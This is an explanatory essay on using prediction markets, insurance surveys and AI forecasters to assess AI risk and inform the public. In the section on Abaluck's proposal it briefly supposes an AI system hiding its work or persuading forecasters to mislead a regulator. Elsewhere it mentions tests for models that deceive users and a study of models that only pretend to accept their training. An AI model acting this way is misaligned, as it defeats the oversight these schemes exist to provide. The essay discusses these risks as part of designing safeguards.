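# Prediction markets as a tool for informing the public about AI risk and improving AI safety assessments

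## What is a prediction market, and what could one do for AI safety?

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell event contracts, whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. A YES contract usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO contract does the reverse. The price of a YES contract is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. Researchers have run prediction markets on elections since 1988, and companies now run them on almost any subject, above all sports. Economists, forecasters and people who work on AI safety have proposed using them for questions about AI, such as how likely a serious accident is or whether a company will keep a safety promise.

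### One contract, from listing to payout

A contract on a statement such as "a government agency officially reports a serious AI incident by 31 December" has no price when an exchange first lists it. Polymarket, one of the two leading exchanges, explains in its documentation that the first price appears when one person offers to buy YES and another offers to buy NO, at prices that add up to a dollar. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* describes the same kind of matching on the other leading exchange.

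Suppose Ann thinks the chance of such a report is about 20%, and Ben thinks it is nearer 5%. Ann buys 100 YES contracts at 12 cents each, for $12, and Ben buys 100 NO contracts at 88 cents each, for $88. Together they have put in $100, exactly enough to pay whichever of them is right. If an agency reports an incident, Ann collects the $100, gaining $88, and Ben loses his $88. If no agency reports one by the end of December, Ben collects the $100, gaining $12, and Ann loses her $12. Either of them can also sell before then. If an alarming story in October pushes the YES price to 30 cents, Ann can sell her contracts for $30, a profit of $18.

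Both of them think they have made a good trade, and the arithmetic shows why people read 12 cents as 12%. Ann expects to gain 0.20 × $100 − $12 = $8. Ben expects 0.95 × $100 − $88 = $7. Somebody who put the chance at exactly 12% would expect 0.12 × $100 − $12 = $0 from buying YES, and nothing from buying NO either, and so would stay out. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy YES, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to push it down. (Fees take a little off. Under an older fee schedule of Kalshi's, Ann's purchase would have cost an extra 74 cents.)

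The 12% figure is only approximate, though. *Prediction Markets in Theory and Practice* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that the price matches traders' average belief only under particular assumptions about their wealth and attitude to risk, although the gap is usually small. The paper also reports that traders tend to pay too much for unlikely events. This matters here because many of the AI events people worry about are unlikely.

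The price also isn't the share of bettors who chose YES. *Betting on war?*, a critical column in the Los Angeles Times, mistakenly reported a 27-cent price on Gavin Newsom's nomination as "27% of bettors" backing the governor. In Ann and Ben's market, half of the bettors chose YES, but the price was 12 cents.

The displayed number may not be a price at which anyone can trade. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest price a seller will take, so a displayed 12% could mean that buyers offer 8 cents and sellers want 16. If that gap is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the last traded price instead, which may be old. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much, and thin when they cannot. In a thin market, a single person with a few hundred dollars and a strong opinion can set the displayed probability.

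Somebody then has to decide whether the event happened, which is called resolving the contract. Exchanges do this differently. On many Polymarket contracts, according to Polymarket, a person proposes the outcome and puts up a bond, others can challenge it within a set period, and a separate system called UMA settles any dispute. Kalshi determines the outcome itself from sources named in the contract. Exchanges can therefore reach different decisions from the same facts. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) recalls a question about whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing onstage at the Super Bowl counted as performing. Polymarket ruled that it did, while Kalshi declined to decide and more or less gave refunds.

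Contracts of this kind on AI safety already exist. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* pays $1 for YES if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused the development or training of any model, or any other AI research, "for safety reasons" before a stated date. Kalshi determines the outcome from the four companies' own releases and reporting by The New York Times. An undated Solflare listing, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, showed YES at 13% for the version that runs to the end of 2026. In a comment preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, one Kalshi user found the question odd because, the user said, companies routinely hold models back over safety concerns.

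The complaint was fair. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued. Ann and Ben could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about who should get the $100, because postponing a run that had not yet begun may or may not count as "pausing" training.

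### Exchanges, play money and forecasting sites

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and began as an international platform outside the commission's control. It added a regulated American arm in late 2025.

Play-money markets such as Manifold work in much the same way, except that people trade points they cannot convert to cash. Traders risk their standing on the site rather than money, but almost anyone can open a market on almost any question, including those too obscure or awkward for a commercial exchange.

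Metaculus users state probabilities rather than trade, so it is not a market, although journalists often mention it alongside prediction markets. The site combines the forecasts and uses a scoring rule to reward accuracy. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the question resolved No for all three companies. Forecasters can still win money. A Metaculus employee, commenting under the essay *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, pointed to a $35,000 prize pool for a tournament on AI and jobs.

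One type can also rely on another to resolve its questions. The play-money market *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, which stood at 12% in one saved copy, took its resolution from a Metaculus question.

### Telling a good forecast from a bad one

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. In August 2026 Angie Nixon won Florida's Democratic primary for the US Senate after Kalshi's traders had given her a 5% chance, according to an analysis described in HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026). Her win doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. To test a market's forecasts, we can collect many of them and check whether events priced at 5% happen about 5% of the time, events priced at 70% about 70% of the time, and so on. Forecasts that pass this test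 are well calibrated.

The Brier score puts a number on each forecast's error. Write the forecast as a decimal, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap between them. The average over all the forecasts is the score, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives three events chances of 12%, 70% and 40%, and only the 70% event happens:

- 12%, did not happen: (0.12 − 0)² = 0.0144
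- 70%, happened: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.0900
- 40%, did not happen: (0.40 − 0)² = 0.1600

The sum is 0.2644, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.088. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which events to worry about. Suppose two of twenty events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Another who gives a 50% chance to four events, including the two that happen, and 0% to the rest is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.05.

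Forecasts of rare events are harder to judge by score. If a kind of disaster strikes in one year out of a hundred, a forecaster who gives it a 1% chance every year will score 0.0099 over the century, and one who says it is impossible will score 0.01. The scores are nearly identical, even though the second forecaster ruled out a disaster that happened.

### From idea futures to a sports business

People bet on American presidential elections as far back as George Washington's, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz note. The case for taking betting prices seriously usually starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. In 1988 the University of Iowa opened a small market on that year's presidential election. Its final prices were closer to the vote shares than six major polls were, according to *When Markets Beat the Polls* (Stix,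 2008).

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the idea furthest. Before the Web existed, Hanson worked with people who were trying to build something like it and who hoped that making criticism easier to find would improve public debate. In the Cato Institute's podcast interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he recalls doubting that this would be enough and wondering whether betting could produce a more honest consensus. This led him to propose "idea futures". George Mason University's profile *Robin D. Hanson* credits him as a principal architect of an internal market at the software firm Xanadu in 1990, of the web-based Foresight Exchange, which started in 1994, and of a Pentagon project on geopolitical risks that ran from 2001 to 2003. Bad publicity ended the Pentagon project.

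In a 2008 article in Science, Kenneth Arrow and 21 other scholars, several of them Nobel laureates, urged American regulators to give research markets a legal safe harbour. They had small stakes in mind, perhaps $2,000 per person each year, and did not expect the protection to cover sports.

Combined trading volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). About $42 billion of the July 2026 volume was on sports, during a summer with a football World Cup, and less than $1 billion was on politics. The World Cup does not fully explain the large share for sports, since sports and multi-part bets also made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market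 platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*.

Very little of this money is bet on AI safety questions. Kalshi's contract on a safety pause drew $27,258 in trading between its opening in December 2024 and late February 2026. In July 2026, Kalshi's sports traders traded that much about every two and a half seconds. Traders do bet on other AI questions. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported that a single Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing had drawn $6 million by 28 October.

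Hanson argues that exchanges list what traders enjoy rather than what other people need to know, because traders pay to take part while everyone else reads the price for free. He proposes that whoever wants the information subsidize the market, so that well-informed people can profit by trading there.

### How people assess AI safety now

An AI safety assessment is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm. The company that built the system does most of the work. Its staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for signs that it deceives its users or works around their instructions. The company then publishes a summary when it releases the model, often in a document called a system card. Government institutes and private evaluators also run their own tests, usually with access that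 the company has agreed to give. Test results don't directly measure the chance of a real attack, so experts have to judge it from the results, and often nobody states that chance as a number.

A market might help with three weaknesses in this arrangement. First, knowledge is scattered. An engineer may know what the monitoring software misses, and a biologist may know which step of a dangerous procedure is hardest, but neither may ever see the other's notes. Second, there is a conflict of interest, because the company that grades the model earns money by releasing it, and outside testers may worry about losing their access. Third, a system card describes the model as of a certain date and doesn't include a running probability that changes when someone later finds a new flaw.

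Regulation is another possible remedy. Amodei has proposed laws that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and give independent assessors the same access as employees. These measures would address the conflict of interest directly, and would probably do more to reduce it than a thinly traded market could. But they would not by themselves produce a probability that anyone could follow from week to week.

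The argument that prediction markets pool scattered knowledge is stronger in theory than on today's exchanges, because it depends on informed people being able to trade. Kalshi's pause contract bars employees of the four AI companies and anyone who holds important non-public information about the outcome. There are decent reasons for such a rule, but it excludes the people whose knowledge would be most useful.

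### Improving the assessment and informing the public

Proposals for AI safety markets tend to conflate two purposes that a market could serve. One is to improve the assessment itself, for a company, regulator or evaluator with a decision to make. Such a market is useful only if its price contains information that these people did not already have. It does not have to be public, and a few dozen well-informed employees trading inside a company might be enough.

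The other job is to tell the public how large a risk is. The price could be useful for this even if experts learned nothing from it, because it would combine their scattered opinions into one figure that anybody can look up. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* describes how its writer learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left them stranded. Virologists knew more than Metaculus forecasters at the time, but the writer was not reading virologists. This only works if the number reaches people and they understand what it refers to.

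It is becoming easier to show the public prediction market odds, but harder to help people understand them. CNN has a deal to run Kalshi's odds on screen, and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, has one with Polymarket. An article that 24/7 Wall St. published on 10 October 2026, *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, told investors that the figure was too high to ignore, because traders had real money at risk, but did not mention how much money or what would count as a pause. Anthropic announced its delay a month after that contract's deadline, which does not prove the 40% wrong. But readers could not have judged from the price whether Anthropic's models were safe. A company may stop training because it has found something alarming or because it is more careful than its rivals, and the contract pays the same $1 in both cases.

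## What has been proposed for AI?

Anyone who wants forecasts of AI risk to be useful has to decide who pays for them, who trades, what the questions are and who acts on the answers. Proposals differ most on who acts. Some would only publish a price. Others would have a regulator charge AI companies according to the forecast risk, or stop their work when that risk rises too high. Several of these proposals are not strictly prediction markets, because nobody trades.

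Five proposals cover most of the range, and none has been implemented. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh ask rich sponsors to fund markets on AI's progress and its effect on jobs. In the forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, Cleo Nardo makes a case for subsidized markets as a way to learn what happens inside AI companies. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, designs a compulsory government insurance scheme for AI disasters. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would put AI forecasters inside the companies and use their probabilities to trigger a pause. An older suggestion is that a company such as OpenAI should stake something of its own on its safety claims.

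| Proposal | Who pays | Who trades or forecasts | What the question is | Who acts on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh | AI companies, technology firms, donors | Traders on a public exchange | How many people will work in an occupation, and what AI will be able to do | Students, employers and policymakers, if they wish |
| Nardo | Whoever wants more transparency | The public and company insiders | What AI companies have built and how risky it is | The public and policymakers, if they wish |
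| Company wager | The company, in reputation or money | Nobody needs to trade | Whether the company can control its AI | The public and politicians |
| Trout | AI developers, through a fee on each training run | Experts and developers answer a survey | How likely a given disaster is | A government insurer, which sets the fee |
| Abaluck | Not settled; a government agency or its contractor runs the system | AI forecasters, with staff markets as an extra | How likely a disaster is if a company carries on as planned | A regulator, at a threshold fixed in advance |

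### Prices for anyone to read

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose contracts on how many Americans will work in a given occupation one, two and five years from now, and how much they will earn. Official labour statistics would settle the contracts. A student could check the prospects of a job before training for it, and a government could do the same before paying for retraining. Retraining a redundant bookkeeper for another job takes years, and the money is wasted if that job has also disappeared by the end.

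They would add contracts on AI's abilities, such as scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, or whether a robot can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested. The two kinds of contract would be more useful together. For example, if traders expected abilities to rise quickly but employment to hardly change, we would learn that they expect businesses to adopt AI slowly.

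This proposal is only partly about safety, since none of the suggested contracts covers accidents or attacks. The contracts on AI abilities are the most relevant to safety, because a regulator who knows roughly when a dangerous ability will arrive has time to prepare for it.

The sponsors would pay traders to keep offers to buy and sell open, which makes it worthwhile for others to do research and trade. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh don't know how much money this would take, and say they need a large backer to find out. A trader who replied to the essay worried that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a heavily traded price that signals confidence but adds no new information. This worry seems overstated if sponsors pay only for liquidity, because other people then set the price with their own money. It applies more to the choice of questions, since an AI company willing to sponsor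 a market on coding benchmarks may not want to sponsor one on its own accidents.

In *Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting*, a Polymarket trader asked donors in 2025 to fund a cheaper version, which would use $55,000 to pay liquidity rewards of $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months. Polymarket was then paying $5 a day on a market about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with an average of $17,000 a day across the whole site. The trader acknowledged that they stood to profit from the extra rewards and offered not to trade in the sponsored markets.

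Someone replying to the trader asked a more basic question, which was why better predictions should lead to better outcomes. This is a fair challenge to every proposal that involves only publishing a price. A reliable forecast that AI will soon be able to design viruses might prompt a health ministry to prepare, but it might also prompt a rival company to hurry. The price helps the people who act on it first, and they may not care about safety.

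Some forecasts on these subjects already exist. The Metaculus tournament on AI and jobs covers employment and wages by occupation, and pays a team of forecasters from the top 0.2% of the site's users to take part. On 31 August, PYMNTS (2026), a business news and research firm, announced a two-year partnership with the exchange Crypto.com to offer contracts on AI. The contracts cover how widely people and companies use AI, not whether it is safe. According to the firm's page *The AI Prediction Market*, its own surveys settle the contracts. The page describes those surveys as independent, although PYMNTS is also a partner in the market. In September, the contract titles on the page were still marked as placeholders.

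*Save 2050* (2026) makes one of the most ambitious proposals, a worldwide prediction system for the upheaval that advanced AI may bring. It acknowledges that the whole approach is weakened if participants come mostly from rich, well-connected groups, because the "planetary will" that the system reports will be theirs. It also warns that contracts running to 2050 could break gambling or securities law, and suggests rewarding some forecasters with reputation instead of cash.

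A market price, however accurate, is only useful if people use it. In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column that had long predicted that prediction markets would transform society, admitted that they hadn't. Traders had put $6 million into a question about whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out by the end of the month, and gave it a 20% chance. News articles about the protests in Iran did not mention the figure. An Asterisk article by the person who built Google's current internal market in 2020 suggests judging markets by demand from people who want the forecast and have no interest in betting. Sponsors can't buy this demand the way they can buy liquidity.

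### Getting at what the companies know

Nardo argues that AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and that trading could reveal some of this information. An employee who has seen an alarming test result could profit by trading on it, which would move the price without the employee having to publish anything. If the market is too small to make trading worthwhile, people who want more transparency could subsidize it. Nardo cites the Democrats' replacement of Joe Biden as their presidential candidate in 2024 as evidence that politicians respond to market prices. The example is weak because party leaders also had bad polls, worried donors and a disastrous televised debate to consider.

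There is better evidence that insiders will reveal information. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* recounts how, in 2023, people with inside knowledge traded on a Manifold market and so revealed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI before its release. They did this for play money. But the Center was about to publish the statement anyway, while an employee who reveals a flaw that a company wants to keep secret would risk their job.

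Nardo lists several problems with the idea. Some information is dangerous to leak, and people inside a company may behave worse if they expect market prices to reveal their decisions. For instance, a company could tell fewer of its staff about test results, or not run the tests. Nardo also wonders whether the markets would make AI companies even richer, since they have the best information and the best AI systems to trade with. Exchanges may also bar the people Nardo wants to attract, as Kalshi does in its contract on a safety pause.

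The company wager would ask a company to voluntarily reveal what it knows. In the original version, OpenAI would stake its reputation on a prominent claim about its ability to control its AI, specific enough that everyone would notice if it proved false. A spectacular failure might persuade the public and politicians to accept strict limits on AI, while success would be evidence that such limits were unnecessary.

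A suitable claim is hard to find. It must be testable and bear on whether AI is dangerous enough to need extreme measures, and the public must care about the result. The main obstacle is that the company must also be willing to make the claim, and it gains very little by arranging a public test it might fail. Critics of the idea replied that nobody needs to wait for OpenAI, because people who fear AI could make surprising, testable predictions themselves, and their record would show how far to trust the larger warning. Defenders answered that they had already done so, and that the optimists' forecasts were just as hard to test.

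Staking money instead would make the claim easier to compare with others, but a large company could treat the loss of a few million dollars as an advertising cost. If it bet on an open exchange, its purchases would also raise the apparent chance that its safeguards work.

### Charging developers for risk

Trout's scheme would require every developer that trains a model above a certain size to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts would estimate their probabilities in a regular survey, perhaps yearly. If the agency put the damage from one kind of disaster at $100 billion, and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000 for a model of a given size, a fee equal to the expected damage would be 0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million. A developer could lower future fees by showing the experts that the risk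 had fallen.

Trout can't wait for a disaster to find out which survey respondents were right, and therefore pays them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns money if it is more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the question is whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a given disaster. Everyone predicts that 20% of respondents will say yes, but 40% do:

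- each person who said yes scores ln(0.40 / 0.20) ≈ 0.69
- each person who said no scores ln(0.60 / 0.80) ≈ −0.29

People score better by answering honestly because they treat their own evidence as a clue to what others have seen. An engineer who has watched safeguards fail will suspect that other engineers have too, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than most people predict. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

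This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Developers have an obvious reason to lie, because a high estimate raises their fees. Trout would make independent experts the great majority of respondents, and might ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. A developer's honest answer would then raise only its competitors' fees. Developers could still agree to report low numbers, so Trout also proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers.

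The method's scores depend on other people's answers and never on what happens, so experts who honestly share a mistaken belief can keep collecting payments, whereas traders in a market would lose money when events proved them wrong. Trout also acknowledges that the insurance would be worthless in the case of human extinction, since no government would be left to pay. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax on risky training, with the revenue going to safety research.

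AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a defined disaster happens. Investors would charge for this risk through the higher return, which would therefore partly reflect how likely they think the disaster is. Suppose a safe one-year investment pays 4%, and investors think there is a 1% chance that the bond will become worthless. To match the safe investment on average, the bond must pay a return *y* such that 0.99 × (1 + *y*) = 1.04, so *y* is about 5.05%. The 1% risk adds about one percentage point to the return, although real investors would want more than that for taking it.

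*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) applies the idea to today's AI systems and leaves extinction aside. Developers of riskier and less predictable systems would have to pay investors more, which would give those developers a reason to make their systems safer.

The usual objection to such schemes is that investors and insurers base prices on past losses, and AI has caused few large ones. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls this the core challenge. Trout's survey avoids the problem only by substituting expert opinion for the missing data. Trout, who now works for the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reports that some major insurers are excluding AI from their policies while new firms compete to cover it. Private insurers may therefore price everyday AI losses well before any government prices the risk of an AI disaster.

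### Letting the number decide

The proposal by Abaluck, an economist, leaves the least to human discretion. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The forecasters would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if each company carried on as planned. A company whose estimate passed a threshold would have to stop developing new frontier models, and could resume only after the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

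The questions would be specific. In one of Abaluck's examples, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the general public before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The question is how likely it is that, by June 2029, an incident in which GPT-7 played a substantial part would kill at least a million people.

Markets have a supporting role in Abaluck's proposal. The AI forecasters would use public market prices as one input, and companies could give employees money that they had to use to trade on internal markets. Abaluck prefers to rely mainly on AI forecasters because they can answer many questions and constantly update their answers, whereas each market needs its own willing traders.

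Abaluck says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would plainly call for immediate action, but leaves lower thresholds to further study. One option Abaluck mentions for combining risks is to use the highest single risk as the headline number. With five independent dangers at 3% each, the headline number would be 3%, but the chance of at least one of them happening would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

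Companies would worry about their secrets, particularly if a forecaster built on one company's model read another company's code. Abaluck would run the forecasters on sealed systems that release only the probabilities, plus explanations for the regulator. Abaluck also proposes penalties, up to criminal prosecution, for companies that hide evidence to avoid a pause. An AI system that hides its own work, or that persuades the forecasters to mislead the regulator, is harder to deal with. Using several different forecasters, and not telling the companies which ones, should make both more difficult, but Abaluck doesn't claim that it would always work.

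The proposal depends on good forecasters, and Abaluck wants them tested on ordinary events, such as the release dates of new models, before anyone relies on them. When the proposal appeared in June 2026, the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI. AI forecasters have since equalled or beaten them on standard questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But experts still thought AI was worse than top humans at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and both humans and AI had repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Abaluck's scheme needs conditional forecasts about AI, so it depends on skills that remain in doubt. A high forecast would also be hard to check, because the pause would prevent the situation it described.

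Outsiders can already produce a rough version of Abaluck's idea. FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027* forecasts whether Anthropic will formally move to a higher tier of safeguards, using public documents such as the company's policies and its system card. FutureSearch builds AI forecasters, so this is close to what Abaluck has in mind, but it has no access to the code or research notes and no power to stop anything.

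One small experiment has used market prices to make a decision in AI safety. In autumn 2025 the research start-up Geodesic used play-money markets on Manifold to choose projects for a training programme in Cambridge, England (Geodesic, *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, 2025). "Futarchy" is Robin Hanson's name for choosing the option that traders in a market expect to turn out best. Geodesic divided nine projects into three groups and opened markets on how each would do if chosen. Traders predicted whether a project's post on the forum LessWrong would reach each of two levels of popularity, whether a paper would appear, whether a leading conference would accept it, and whether it would receive ten citations within a year. Geodesic picked the project in each group with the highest average price across its markets and cancelled the trades on the other six. One of the chosen projects was a study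 of whether AI models that only pretend to accept their training keep their original goals.

A trader spotted a flaw in the averaging. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and that paper would have a 50% chance of getting into a conference and a 50% chance of reaching ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to do both. A averages (80 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 60, and B averages (20 + 100 + 100) / 3 ≈ 73. B has the higher average, although A is twice as likely to produce a conference paper (40% against 20%). Geodesic agreed that the rule would choose B, but had wanted a score people could work out quickly and thought such a case unlikely.

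Another reader asked whether Geodesic would pick some projects at random, because prices might otherwise reflect why a project was chosen more than the effects of choosing it. Geodesic declined, arguing that the options were similar and that the mentors who knew the projects best were also trading. Those mentors could also influence the results they were betting on, which matters less with play money than it would with a company's safety budget. The citation count can take up to 21 months to settle after a project starts, and none of the five measures shows whether the research made any AI system safer.

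## How does trading produce a probability?

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the price comes from an order book, a list of everyone's standing offers to buy or sell a contract. Because one YES and one NO contract together always pay $1, an offer to buy NO at 86 cents does the same job as an offer to sell YES at 14 cents, and a single list can hold both. Suppose the order book for Ann and Ben's contract on an officially reported AI incident looks like this:

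| Offer | Price of YES | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 35 cents | 400 |
| Sell | 20 cents | 600 |
| Sell | 16 cents | 300 |
| Sell | 14 cents | 100 |
| Buy | 10 cents | 200 |
| Buy | 8 cents | 500 |

The midpoint between the best offers is 12 cents. Carol has spent a week reading about recent security failures, and now thinks the chance of an official report is 30%. She buys every contract on sale for less than 30 cents, which gives her 1,000 contracts for $14 + $48 + $120 = $182. She expects to earn 0.30 × $1,000 − $182 = $118 for her week's work. The next seller wants 35 cents, which is too much for Carol, so she posts an offer to buy more at 25 cents. The midpoint is now 30 cents, and everyone can see that the price has jumped, even though nobody else knows what Carol read.

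That money comes from the people who sold to her. Some of them are probably market makers, who offer to both buy and sell contracts and hope to profit from the gap between the two prices. A market maker who thinks the chance is 12% and sells at 14 cents expects to make 2 cents on each contract sold to a buyer with no special knowledge. If Carol is right, the market maker loses an average of 16 cents on each contract sold to her at that price. It takes eight sales to uninformed buyers to make up for one sale to Carol. With fewer uninformed buyers, the market maker has to widen the gap or leave. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) traces this problem to a 1985 model by the economists Glosten and Milgrom, in which dealers go broke unless some of their customers trade for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

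Market makers can also withdraw at any moment. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that they can change or cancel their offers when new information arrives. The order book for a market on AI accidents could therefore empty in the first minutes after news of an accident, when the public most wants to know the price.

### Why careful traders might refuse to trade

If everyone were as careful as Carol, there might be no trading. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved that rational people who have no reason to trade except private information will never agree on a bet. Anyone who accepts a bet reveals something about what they know, which should make the other person wary.

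Their example works with Ann and Ben. There are five possible clues about whether an event will happen, and both of them know how likely each combination is:

| Clue | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can tell only whether the clue is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or 5. Ben can tell only whether it is 1, "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". They consider an even bet of $1, which Ann wins if the event happens.

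Suppose the clue is 3. Ann sees "3 or 4", which gives the event a 20/30, or two-thirds, chance of happening. Ben sees "2 or 3", which gives it a two-thirds chance of not happening. If they think no further, both accept.

Now suppose they think further. Ben would refuse if he saw clue 1, because the event would then be 80% likely. So if Ann sees "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, she can conclude the clue is 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse when he sees "4 or 5", because Ann would accept only if the clue were 4. Both would therefore accept only on clue 3, when the event is exactly 50% likely. Neither expects to gain from that bet, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

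The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Traders must agree on how to interpret evidence, have already made any trades they want for insurance, and know that everyone else is rational, that everyone knows this, and so on. In the model, prices can still adjust to reflect everybody's information, but nobody profits from having it, so Carol would have no financial reason to spend a week reading.

Some traders in real markets break these assumptions. Sports fans bet for fun, and many people are too confident in their own opinions. Others hedge by buying a contract that pays out when something else they own loses value. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that most financial markets were created for hedgers and attracted speculators afterwards.

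AI safety questions have few traders of either kind. According to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, even AI's effect on jobs, which directly threatens many firms, has not yet produced enough demand for hedging. A market with few traders also tends to stay that way because, as Chen and Pennock (2012) explain in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, posting an offer there gives away information with little chance of getting a trade. Their remedy is a sponsor willing to lose money, so that traders as a group can expect to gain and it is rational for them to take part.

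### Hanson's automatic market maker

Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a formula that lets people trade at any time and lets the sponsor calculate its maximum loss in advance. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains the rule as a chain of forecasts. Anyone can replace the current forecast with their own if they take over the obligation to pay the previous forecaster.

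In practice, traders just buy contracts from the formula. Suppose there are *n* possible outcomes, and traders hold *q*₁ contracts on the first, *q*₂ on the second, and so on. The cost function is

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between *C* after the purchase and *C* before it. The current price of outcome *i* is

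*p*ᵢ = e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*q*ₙ/*b*))

Buying contracts on an outcome raises that outcome's price and lowers the others, so the prices always add up to $1. With a larger *b*, it takes more contracts to move the price. If all *n* outcomes start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln *n*.

Take a YES/NO market with *b* = $1,000 that starts at 50%. The most the sponsor can lose is $1,000 × ln 2, or about $693. Carol investigates and concludes that the chance is only 10%, so she buys NO until the YES price has fallen to 10 cents:

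- she needs 1,000 × ln 9 ≈ 2,197 NO contracts, because NO must end up nine times as expensive as YES
- she pays $1,000 × (ln 10 − ln 2) ≈ $1,609, with the first contract costing about 50 cents and the last about 90 cents
- if the event does not happen, she collects $2,197 and gains $588
- if it happens, she loses her $1,609
- if 10% is right, she expects to gain 0.9 × $2,197 − $1,609 ≈ $368

A cautious trader would probably stop sooner. If Carol stopped at 20%, she would risk $916 and expect to gain $331. Continuing to 10% would put another $693 at risk and raise her expected gain by only $37. The price may therefore stay some distance from the best-informed trader's estimate unless other traders agree with her and share the risk.

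The sponsor's loss depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome, not on the number of traders. Suppose Dan arrives after Carol and thinks the chance is 20%. He pays $118 for 811 YES contracts, which moves the price from 10 cents to 20 cents. If the event doesn't happen, the sponsor has collected $1,609 from Carol and $118 from Dan, a total of $1,727, and owes Carol $2,197, so it loses $470. It would have lost the same amount if one person had moved the price straight from 50 cents to 20 cents.

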